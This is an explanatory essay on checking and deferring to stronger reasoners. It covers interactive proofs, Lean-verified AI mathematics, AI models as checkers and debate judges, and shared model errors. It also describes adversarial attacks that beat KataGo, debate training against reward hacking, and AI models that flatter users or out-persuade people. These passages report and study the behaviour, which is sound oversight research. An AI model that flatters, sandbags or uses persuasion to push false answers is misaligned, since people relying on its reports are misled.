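The factors are easy to check because multiplying them shows whether they are correct. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a fast program can check. Most computer scientists believe that finding the evidence is sometimes much harder than checking it, but no one has proved this.

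Even a claim that no better answer exists can have a short proof. Suppose a workshop has 4 hours of carpentry and 6 hours of painting available. A chair takes one hour of each and earns £10. A table takes one hour of carpentry and three of painting, and earns £20. A planner says that three chairs and one table earn £50, and that no other plan earns more. A checker can confirm that £50 is the maximum by adding the two time limits together, which gives ten hours. A chair uses two hours in total and a table uses four, so each earns £5 per hour, and ten hours can earn at most £50. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites this kind of evidence, called a dual certificate, as a case where checking is easier than finding.

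### Where checking is as hard as finding

A forecast doesn't come with evidence that lets a weaker reasoner confirm it. If an economist puts the chance of a recession next year at 30%, a checker can look for arithmetic slips and missing data, but can't confirm the figure without judging the economy for herself. Whether a recession then happens won't show whether 30% was right, either.

A chess player's claim that no better move exists is easy to refute by showing a better one, but hard to confirm, because failing to find one proves little. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 729 million ways to play the next six moves, and a better move's advantage may appear only after that.

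*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) argues that some false claims take essentially the same expertise to detect as to correct. One library search is enough to expose an invented book title, but spotting a subtly wrong diagnosis may require another good diagnostician.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good checker. Its approval must track the truth, checking must take far less work than producing an answer, and a solver trained to win its approval must not be able to win it with false answers. The paper argues that only formal domains have such checkers today, and its examples are proof-checking programs, running code and the rules of games. Running code reliably shows what a program does, but the tests may not match what the user asked for, as the faulty coding benchmarks showed.

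### Questioning a stronger prover

When there is no short piece of evidence for an answer, a weak checker can sometimes test it by asking questions that only someone who knows the truth could keep answering correctly. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this idea, the interactive proof, in the 1980s. A verifier with limited computing power and a source of random numbers questions a prover who may be far more capable.

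A colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The friend can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they don't. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

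A similar method works for sums that are too long for the verifier to compute. Let the formula be $x+3y+2xy$, where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so they add up to 10. A dishonest prover says the total is 12.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in $x$ alone, with both values of $y$ already added in. The honest reply is $4x+3$, which gives 3 + 7 = 10 over the two values of $x$. To support a total of 12, the prover has to send a false formula, such as $4x+4$.
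2. The verifier picks a random value of $x$ from 0 to 999, say 57. The false formula gives 232 there and the true one gives 231, so the prover now has to defend 232.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in $y$, with $x$ fixed at 57. The honest reply is $117y+57$, which adds up to 231. The prover has to lie again, perhaps with $116y+58$, which adds up to 232.
4. The verifier picks a random $y$, say 400, and calculates the original formula once, with $x=57$ and $y=400$. The result is 46,857, but the prover's formula gives 46,458, which exposes the lie.

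Each formula is a straight line, and two different lines cross at most once, so a lie has at most a one in 1,000 chance of surviving each random choice. The method saves no work with two inputs, but with 100 inputs the verifier needs only 100 rounds to check a sum over about $10^{30}$ combinations. If the verifier picks from a million numbers instead of a thousand, the chance that it accepts a false total is at most one in 10,000.

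In 1990, Adi Shamir used a method of this kind to prove that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. For many games of limited length, this includes the claim that no better move exists. But the theorem applies only to mathematically exact claims, so this kind of questioning could not establish that the chance of a recession is 30%. An honest prover may also need an astronomical amount of computing power.

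Questioning an AI model in ordinary language comes with no such guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one model question another about its answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, the answers that survived a real challenge were right 27.9 percentage points more often than the rest. When the small model Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Sonnet 4.6, the answers that survived were right 7.1 points less often than the rest, so Haiku's approval after a challenge was a reason for slightly more doubt. Haiku could construct challenges only on topics it half recognised, and it accepted answers it couldn't evaluate.

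### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The checking program doesn't need a method for finding the proof or an explanation of why it works. It is a very weak reasoner by any broad measure, but it can check the work of the best mathematicians and AI models.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. Only some have Lean proofs, which a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

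Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had formal versions. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. One day of scrutiny gives little indication of how many mistakes remain. Readers still depend on human experts to check the results without formal proofs, which may take weeks for a single manuscript.

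A smaller release two months earlier had no such gap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had complete Lean proofs. The published files contained no instances of "sorry", which Lean lets an author write in place of a missing step.

Even with a formal proof, a person has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original question, since a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass. Techno-Science adds that formalisation can't show whether a result is new or important, or how the model found the proof. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat claims about a single AI agent solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can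 replicate them.

A solver that usually fails is still useful if a dependable checker can test its answers. If a model solves one problem in ten, for example, the proof assistant Lean can reject the nine failed attempts, so the user keeps only the correct proof. Without a way to tell which attempt is correct, the user would have little reason to trust any of the ten.

### A checker that makes mistakes

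Most checkers are less reliable than Lean. Say that a stronger reasoner is right 95% of the time, and a weaker one checks its answers. The checker flags 70% of the wrong answers, but also 10% of the right ones. On average, 1,000 answers divide up like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Of the 870 unflagged answers, 15 are wrong, an error rate of 1.7% compared with 5% for all answers. But 95 of the 130 flagged answers (73%) are right. On a yes/no question, switching to the opposite answer after every flag would correct 35 mistakes and introduce 95, reducing accuracy from 95% to 89%. Flagged answers should therefore be re-examined rather than automatically replaced. If a careful second look settled every flagged case correctly, accuracy would rise to 98.5%.

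For the general rule, let $a$ be the stronger reasoner's accuracy, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the checker flags, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the checker flags. Wrong flagged answers make up $(1-a)c$ of the total, and right flagged answers make up $af$. The chance that a flagged answer is wrong is therefore

$$\frac{(1-a)c}{(1-a)c+af},$$

and the error rate among unflagged answers is

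$$\frac{(1-a)(1-c)}{(1-a)(1-c)+a(1-f)}.$$

The second expression is lower than the original error rate, $1-a$, whenever $c$ is greater than $f$. So any checker that flags wrong answers more often than right ones makes the unflagged answers more trustworthy. A flagged answer is more likely wrong than right only if

$$\frac{c}{f}>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

In the example, $c/f$ is 7, so a flagged answer is probably wrong only when the stronger reasoner's accuracy is below 87.5%. At 95% accuracy, the ratio would have to be above 19.

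If the stronger reasoner improves to 99.5% accuracy and the checker stays the same, then out of 10,000 answers the checker flags 35 of the 50 wrong ones and 995 of the 9,950 right ones, so only 3.4% of its flags are correct. Someone has to re-examine about 29 flagged answers to find one mistake, compared with about four before. That may be worthwhile when a mistake could be dangerous, as in a bridge design, but not when it would matter little, as in a restaurant recommendation.

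Many checkers give a score rather than a verdict. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that, if the score is well calibrated, the best policy is to accept answers with high scores, reject those with low scores, and send the rest to a slower, more reliable check. According to the paper, a calibrated checker can still be useless. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a checker that gives every answer a 95% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

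### AI models as checkers

The calculation assumed that the checker's catch rate doesn't change as the solver improves. Zhou and colleagues found that for AI models this rate usually falls. They had 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, judge each other's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning without seeing the correct answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

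If a solver is 95% accurate and a checker flags only 17% of its wrong answers, about 4.2% of the unflagged answers are still wrong, and any false alarms would raise that share. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models often contradict themselves or make other easily visible mistakes. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so its solution looks sound.

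The checkers also tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. This gives up the main advantage of checking, because a checker that can't solve the problem may reject a correct solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections of right answers involved a mistake in the checker's own solution.

A checker that only compares answers with its own can't recognise a better one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models as judges that marked an answer right if it matched their own. A judge like this that is right on 70% of questions will give a perfect solver a score of 70%. As expected, the judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. They overrated less accurate ones, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

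In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They define a checker's gain as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy. For the checker in the table, that is 98.3% minus 95%, or 3.3 percentage points. Gains were generally largest when the checker and the solver came from different model families, and smallest when a model checked its own work. More accurate models gained no more from checking themselves, and were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Checking helped most on mathematics and logic problems.

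Self-checking yields only small gains, perhaps partly because recent models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of older models' solutions.

Their measure is also meant to predict how much accuracy improves when the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. Across 144 pairs of models, it predicted the improvement well, especially when the solver had up to ten attempts. But the prediction depends on mistakes varying between attempts. If a solver has a 95% chance of being right on each attempt at every question, repeated attempts raise its accuracy to 98.3%. If it always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and the checker's misses are random, the checker eventually accepts a wrong answer to each of them and accuracy stays at 95%.

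### Judging a debate between stronger models

A weak checker might do better with help from a strong critic. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a less capable judge decides between them. They hoped that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend. Researchers usually compare this method with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed.

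*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the early experiments. Debate often helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read it, which suggests that much of the benefit came from passing on information. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains when judges had the same information as the debaters.

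Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score compared with consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions.

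| Task | Stronger model, alone | Weaker judge, alone | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 74% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | 7 to 14 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 68% | gpt-oss-20B, 59% | No clear change |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | Qwen3-4B, 52% | No clear change |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% | Gemini 3 Flash, 13% | 14 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 61% | Claude Opus 4.5, 29% | 16 |

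The size of the gap in solving ability doesn't explain the programming results. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and when the judge tested the critic's objections itself. The gpt-oss judge checked the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues inferred these conditions from five pairs of models, so the conditions need to be tested on new pairs.

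Where the critic helped, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The improvement came mostly from the stronger model's ability to check work, and the weaker judge added little.

In these tests, rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. They may matter more in training, when a model learns from the judge's decisions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a weakened judge gained more from extra rounds than the standard judge did. Training with the weakened judge and an extra rebuttal produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

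Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both people and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 human participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life. About half started with a false belief about the subject. Among those who judged alone and were tested on the debated statement, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among other participants, who had a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

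The debate result is weaker than it looks. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92, and the final 53 isn't clearly better than the 46 expected from tossing a coin. The debate group also started lower than the other group, so it had more room to improve.

Among AI judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is too sweeping, since GPT-5.2 clearly benefited. Even before reading the debate, GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than the human judges were afterwards, probably because its training data covered the subjects.

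### Whether AI models share errors

A checker can't catch a mistake it would make itself. Suppose three checkers each flag 70% of wrong answers, and any one flag triggers a second look. If their misses are independent, only 2.7% of the wrong answers escape all three. If 20% of the wrong answers look right to every checker, and each still flags 70% overall, then 20.2% escape, and adding more checkers can't bring the figure below 20%. False alarms still build up as checkers are added. If each of the three independently flags 10% of the right answers, together they flag 27%.

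AI models share many errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on a large multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another test with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Pairs of more accurate models shared more errors, even after accounting for whether the same company had made both.

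Assuming random choice underestimates how often unrelated models make the same mistake, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 60% of mistaken answers and the other two attract 20% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong will match 44% of the time, which is still well below 60%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more similar among the more capable models. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

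Faulty answer keys may partly explain why stronger models seem to share more errors. When the key has a wrong answer, two models that both give the right one will appear to share an error. If 2% of the key's entries are wrong, they account for about 3% of the apparent errors of a model that is truly right 60% of the time, but over a quarter of those of a model that is right 95% of the time. Shared errors would then seem to increase with model strength even if the models' real mistakes were unrelated.

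Weaker models can make different errors from stronger ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, even though the models came from three different companies. Five small open models averaged 66%, and the correlation between their errors and those of six leading models was 0.07.

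These averages allow a comparison of two possible checkers for a 92% accurate model. In both rows, the checker picks its own answer, and any disagreement with the model's answer counts as a flag.

| Checker | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Error rate if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 40% | 4% | 5.1% |
| A small open model | 55% | 33% | 5.5% |

The small model catches more mistakes because its errors are less like the leading model's. But it also raises far more false alarms, and the answers it leaves unflagged are no more accurate. Which checker is better depends on how much work it takes to re-examine an answer compared with how much harm a missed mistake does.

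Mixed panels of judges also had inconsistent results. On that dataset, a majority vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a panel of six leading and five small open models. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68%. Hossain and colleagues conclude that more independent evidence doesn't always produce the most accurate vote.

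Leading models still disagree often enough to expose some of each other's mistakes. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pairs of models with more than 60% accuracy on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning disagreed on 16–38% of the questions. At least one model in the pair was wrong each time they disagreed.

Weaker models can also help train stronger ones. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller models that had already been trained on the task. The larger models improved most when their mistakes had differed from those of the smaller models. After this training, they correctly answered 42% of the questions that the smaller model had got right and a larger model trained on the true answers had missed. Those correct answers must have come from something the smaller model got right.

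### Strong Go programs with a weak spot

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that a weaker reasoner can exploit errors in a very strong one. Both players have the same information, and the best programs normally beat even top professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how researchers trained an AI specifically to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs.

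In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The AI opponent got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the ring, and it lost the game.

People can use the same strategy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of its authors, an expert but not professional Go player, used it to beat KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server.

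The weakness was hard to remove. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, which made it much better at resisting the original attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new AI opponent still won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024, and that a human expert could reproduce the attacks.

KataGo can lose these games and still be far stronger on average, because ordinary games rarely reach such positions. A person watching it play might not notice its mistakes unaided, since the researchers found the weakness by training a program against it. A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore poor protection against someone who can search for the questions a system gets wrong and ask those.

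## Deciding how far to defer

Someone who can't check a stronger reasoner's answer still has to decide what to believe after hearing it. Suppose a patient reads her own blood test and puts the chance that she has a thyroid disorder at 30%. Her doctor has seen the same results and says 10%. Philosophers disagree about how much weight, if any, the patient should still give her own reasons, and the dispute matters most when the doctor is good but not perfect.

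### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that an authority's belief replaces your other reasons for and against a claim. On this view, the patient should move to 10% and stop counting her own reading of the test. Jennifer Lackey defends the total evidence view, which treats an expert's word as weighty evidence to combine with everything else you know. The patient might then settle on 11% or 12%.

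Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends a narrower kind of preemption, which he developed with Constantin. It depends on the difference between outweighing a reason and undercutting it. Suppose some widgets look red to you. If several reliable people tell you that the widgets are white, their word may outweigh what you see. If a colleague tells you that a red lamp is shining on the widgets, their red look no longer supports the belief that they are red, though she hasn't given you evidence that they aren't. Philosophers call her information an undercutting defeater. Grundmann thinks an expert's verdict likewise undercuts your own reading of evidence that the expert has already considered. The doctor's answer is a sign that the results, read properly, support 10%, so the patient can no longer rely on her own reading of them.

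Grundmann illustrates the argument with a pupil who learns Einstein's view of simultaneity, which conflicts with her everyday experience. Einstein had the same experience and was far better at judging what it implied. If the pupil treats her experience as further evidence, she will depart at least slightly from his view, and Grundmann argues that any such departure is most likely irrational.

The argument requires that the pupil have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence Einstein lacked, that he relied on something outside physics, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. The first condition comes close to requiring that she and Einstein have the same information, and the third that the question be well posed.

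Even under these conditions, the argument has a gap, because an expert's probability is seldom exactly the one that the evidence supports. If the doctor says 10% but the blood test supports 12%, a patient who settles on 11% is closer to the supported probability than the doctor is. Departing from the doctor's answers makes her more accurate only if it brings her closer to the supported probability on average. If the doctor is an ideal reasoner, it can't, and the total evidence view also gives 10%.

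### Accuracy and double counting

The best-known argument for preemption appeals to track records. Joseph Raz devised it for political authority, and Zagzebski applied it to belief. If an authority is right on more yes/no questions than you are, and you keep your own answer in some of your disagreements, chosen at random, you will be less accurate than she is. The doctor who sometimes overruled a more accurate AI system had the same problem.

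*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) quotes a definition by Bokros, on which someone is an authority for you on a claim if you judge her expected accuracy on it to be higher than yours would be without her. If you adopt her probability, your expected accuracy equals hers. If adopting any other probability lowered your expected accuracy, full deference would always be best.

One objection is that you could defer except when you are certain that the authority is wrong. This works only if you are right more often than she is in those cases. Defenders of the argument reply that, if you are, she isn't your authority on those claims. The reply is consistent, but it means you have to know who is more reliable on each claim, and you can't learn that from a good general record.

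A more serious objection to full deference is that a weighted average of your answer and the authority's can be more accurate than either, even when you can't identify any of the authority's mistakes. This happened with the two bridge analysts when their errors were unrelated. Full deference is best only when giving your own answer any weight would make the result less accurate.

The double-counting argument for preemption concerns evidence that the expert and the layperson share. Suppose a disease is as likely as not before anyone examines the patient, and a rash is four times as common in people who have it. From the rash alone, the patient puts her chance of having the disease at 80%. The doctor has seen the rash and also a blood result that is half as common in people with the disease, which brings the odds down to 2 to 1, or 67%. If the patient now multiplies the doctor's odds by four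 because of the rash, she counts the rash twice and gets 8 to 1, or 89%. If 89% were the better answer, the doctor should adopt it too, even though the patient knows nothing that the doctor doesn't.

This is a good argument against counting shared evidence twice, but the total evidence view doesn't require that. Someone who knows that the doctor has already considered the rash can avoid counting it again. She still has a reason to remember it, because it would support her original 80% if she later discovered that the doctor was unqualified.

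### Outrageous answers

Zagzebski discusses a case that has become the standard test of these views. In Jäger's version, a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, or one every 22 seconds.

On the total evidence view, you can refuse the pills because your reasons for thinking they would harm you outweigh the doctor's word. Preemption seems to leave you with no objection, because the doctor's word has replaced those reasons. Zagzebski replies that you can withdraw your judgement that the doctor is an authority. Jäger likewise says you should stop treating her as your medical authority, because a person can be an authority at one time and not at another.

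Grundmann objects that Zagzebski's reply uses reasons that preemption has already excluded. You can't show that your colleague was wrong about the red lamp by looking at the widgets again, however red they look. He therefore lets you reject an expert's answer only for reasons from outside the expert's domain. Other experts may disagree with her, her answer may contain a logical mistake, or it may conflict with what another discipline has established. The patient could point to the leaflet in the packet, which other experts wrote, or to the fact that nobody can physically take a pill every 22 seconds and also sleep.

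Grundmann also argues that absurdity alone is no reason to reject an answer, because some true answers seem absurd to people without training. Suppose a rope fits tightly around the equator and you add 12 metres to it. Most people guess that the average gap between the rope and the ground would be close to zero, but it would be 1.9 metres. A circle's circumference is 2π times its radius, so an extra 12 metres adds 12/2π metres to the radius, whatever the size of the Earth.

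His comparison with the lamp is misleading in one respect. Red light makes white widgets look red, so their colour is no evidence about whether your colleague was right. But an answer that seems absurd is evidence of a mistake, like a flag from an unreliable checker, if an expert's wrong answers seem absurd more often than her right ones. To see how strong this evidence is, suppose an expert is wrong 1% of the time and half of her wrong answers seem absurd to you. These figures and the others are invented.

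| Subject | Right answers that seem absurd | Chance that an absurd-seeming answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doses of medicine | 0.1% | 83% |
| Modern physics | 30% | 1.7% |

On these figures, a patient should take seriously her sense that an answer is absurd, but a physics student should mostly ignore the same feeling. Grundmann's rule is too strict for the patient. But if a reasoner's methods are far beyond yours, many of its right answers may seem absurd, so the feeling will be weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

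### Reflection and Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues approach deference through probabilities. The traditional principle, Reflection, tells you to adopt the expert's opinions once you learn what they are. For a single claim $q$, it requires

$$\pi(q\mid P(q)=t)=t,$$

where $\pi$ is your probability and $P(q)$ is the expert's. If she says 75%, you should say 75%.

Reflection fails for experts who doubt their own status. Suppose "the expert" means whoever in a hospital is best at reading scans, and that person is Ana, but she is only 80% sure of it. If you learn that Ana is the expert, you should be certain that she is. But Reflection requires you to adopt all her opinions, so you would be only 80% sure.

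Under New Reflection, a common repair, you adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. In their example, exactly one of two possibilities is true, and the expert always gives 80% to the false one. If she learned that her opinions were the expert's, she could work out which possibility was true, so you can satisfy New Reflection. But if you let her bet for you on her actual opinions, you would lose every time.

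They propose Total Trust instead. It requires that, for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

$$E_\pi[X\mid E(X)\ge t]\ge t.$$

Here $E(X)$ is the expert's estimate and $E_\pi$ is yours. In words, if you learn that her estimate is at least some number, yours should be at least that number too, and likewise for "at most". Your estimate doesn't have to match hers exactly.

Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to two other conditions. One is that, for any decision, you expect to do at least as well using the expert's opinions as using your current ones. The other is that you expect her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure, by which they mean strictly proper scoring rules, extended from probabilities to estimates of any quantity.

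A better score on one measure isn't enough reason to defer to someone, as an example adapted from their paper shows. Suppose a forecaster says 90% on half of all days and 40% on the rest. It rains on 80% of the first group and never on the second. Her Brier score is 0.165, better than the 0.24 of someone who says 40% every day. Now suppose you are offered a bet worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 85%. She would take it whenever she said 90%, although the chance on those days is only 80%. You would do better to decide for yourself and never bet.

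### Improving on a better forecaster

Total Trust allows you to prefer someone's judgement to your own and still improve on it. Suppose a long record shows how often it rains after each of a forecaster's predictions. For every 120 days, the averages are:

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 25% | 70 | 21 | 30% |
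| 0% | 14 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 48 of the 120 days, so you would put the chance of rain at 40% before hearing a forecast. If she says 75%, you should say 70%, which breaks Reflection. But you still totally trust her about rain. When she says at least 75%, it rains on 27 of 36 days, which is exactly 75%. When she says at most 25%, it rains on 21 of 84 days, or 25%.

Suppose you run an outdoor café. Hiring a marquee costs £72 a day and prevents £100 of losses if it rains, so the marquee is worth hiring only when the chance of rain is above 72%.

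| Basis for the decision | Days with a marquee | Total cost over 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Your 40% | 0 | £4,800 |
| Her forecast | 36 | £4,692 |
| Your probability after hearing her forecast | 6 | £4,632 |

If you had to choose in advance between your 40% and her forecasts, letting her decide would be the better choice. Hearing her forecast, correcting it and then deciding yourself is better still. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.240 for your 40%, 0.177 for her forecasts and 0.175 for your corrected ones.

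The correction uses only the fact that the forecaster's 75% forecasts run five points too high, so it requires no knowledge of meteorology. Grundmann could accept it, because her record is evidence from outside her domain. The bridge analysts are a harder case for him, because the improvement there comes from the weaker analyst's own reading of the evidence.

Total Trust and Reflection can also differ when the expert doesn't doubt herself. Dorst and colleagues describe such a case, in which the expert says 60% and you should say 50%, but you would still rather use her opinions than your prior ones for decisions on that question. The two principles coincide when the expert has no self-doubt and you defer to her on every question.

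You cannot improve on a superior's answers if she is ideal and you have no information that she lacks. If she is nearly ideal, you can improve on them only slightly. Correcting a known bias of five percentage points improves the expected Brier score by 0.0025, while correcting a bias of one point improves it by only 0.0001.

Small biases are also hard to detect. Among forecasts of 75%, a five-point bias would reach twice its standard error after about 300 forecasts, and a one-point bias after about 7,500. A developer may replace an AI model before anyone has collected that many outcomes. So it can be sensible to adopt a reasoner's answer unchanged well before the reasoner is ideal, because you can't tell a useful correction from noise.

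### What Bostrom's principle supports

Bostrom's advice to defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible relies on the premise that its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. That premise alone doesn't justify full deference on every question. A reasoner can be more accurate on average and still have weak spots that people know about, as KataGo did. Its answers might also improve if combined with a weaker reasoner's, as long as their errors were different enough.

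For the kind of mind Bostrom describes, these exceptions might be few. If it knew everything we know and was close to ideal on a factual question, we would have almost nothing to add, so it would be reasonable to defer to it by default on such questions. The case for deferring to current AI models is weaker, because even the leading ones do worse than people on some kinds of question.

Deferring to a system's beliefs also differs from letting it choose your aims. Dorst and colleagues compare deference to giving someone power of attorney, and in their theory the expert's opinions guide decisions that serve your aims. A superintelligence might correctly judge that an operation has a 90% chance of adding two years to your life and a 40% chance of leaving you in pain. You could accept both probabilities and still refuse the operation because you care more about avoiding pain than about living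 longer. A system with different aims could choose badly for you even if its beliefs were perfectly accurate.

### Knowing who is stronger on this question

Every rule for deferring requires you to judge who is stronger, and that judgement can be wrong. Jäger distinguishes people who are in a better position to know from people who are only believed to be. He argues that conspiracy theorists and people who habitually believe fake news typically choose the wrong authorities, sometimes including themselves.

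He also says that we wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. A gap that small is hard to detect. If their errors were independent, both people would have to answer the same 3,300 or so questions for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

Even a large gap in expertise may not apply to your question. Grundmann ties expertise to a method as well as a subject. An astronomer can predict a comet's return far better than you can, but when it appears, she is no better at telling by eye that it is there. A doctor may know much more than you about the causes of pain, but you are the better judge of whether you are in pain. Before deferring, it helps to ask what method the question calls for and whether the other person's record comes from using that method.

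If you remain unsure, you can defer partly. Suppose the patient with the blood test is 90% sure that the doctor is the better judge of it. If she would adopt the doctor's 10% if she were certain of this, and keep her own 30% if she were certain of the opposite, she should settle on

$$0.9\times10\%+0.1\times30\%=12\%.$$

This assumes that the two answers don't change her view of who is better, though an outrageous answer would. The result also supports the total evidence view, since her own probability keeps some influence as long as she has any doubt about the doctor.

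The same doubt matters when two advisers disagree on a yes/no question. If their accuracies are 90% and 70%, as before, and their errors are independent, the better adviser is right in 79% of disagreements. If you are only 90% sure which adviser is better, the one you favour is right in about 74%.

A candidate's record on similar questions and the opinions of other experts who reached their views independently are better evidence of who is stronger than the candidate's own word, which can't settle the question because you would need to trust the candidate already.

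### Knowing that the answer is sincere

What an adviser tells you may differ from what he believes. Suppose an adviser knows the right answer to 95% of yes/no questions, but on a random 30% of them states the opposite of what he believes. His answers are right only 68% of the time, so you would do better with an honest adviser who is right 70% of the time.

Insincerity is unlikely to be random, though. A financial adviser might answer honestly whenever he has nothing to gain and mislead you only about products that earn him a commission. If most of his record comes from questions where he had nothing to gain, it will look excellent but be no guide to his advice on those products. To judge that advice, you need to know how his past recommendations turned out when he stood to earn a commission.

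AI models can also give worse answers than they are capable of, for example because training has rewarded them for agreeing with users. A model's accuracy on neutral questions may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy when the user has revealed an opinion.

Total Trust can apply to statements as well as beliefs. You can treat an adviser's stated probabilities as the expert's opinions and ask, for each threshold, whether a stated probability above it should put yours above it too. A sincere adviser and an insincere one may deserve very different treatment even if they have the same beliefs. To judge an adviser's statements, you need a track record from situations in which the adviser had similar incentives.

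A persuasive explanation doesn't show that an adviser is stronger or sincere. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These results are evidence of skill at changing what people believe and do, and an adviser can use that skill to promote a false answer as well as a true one.

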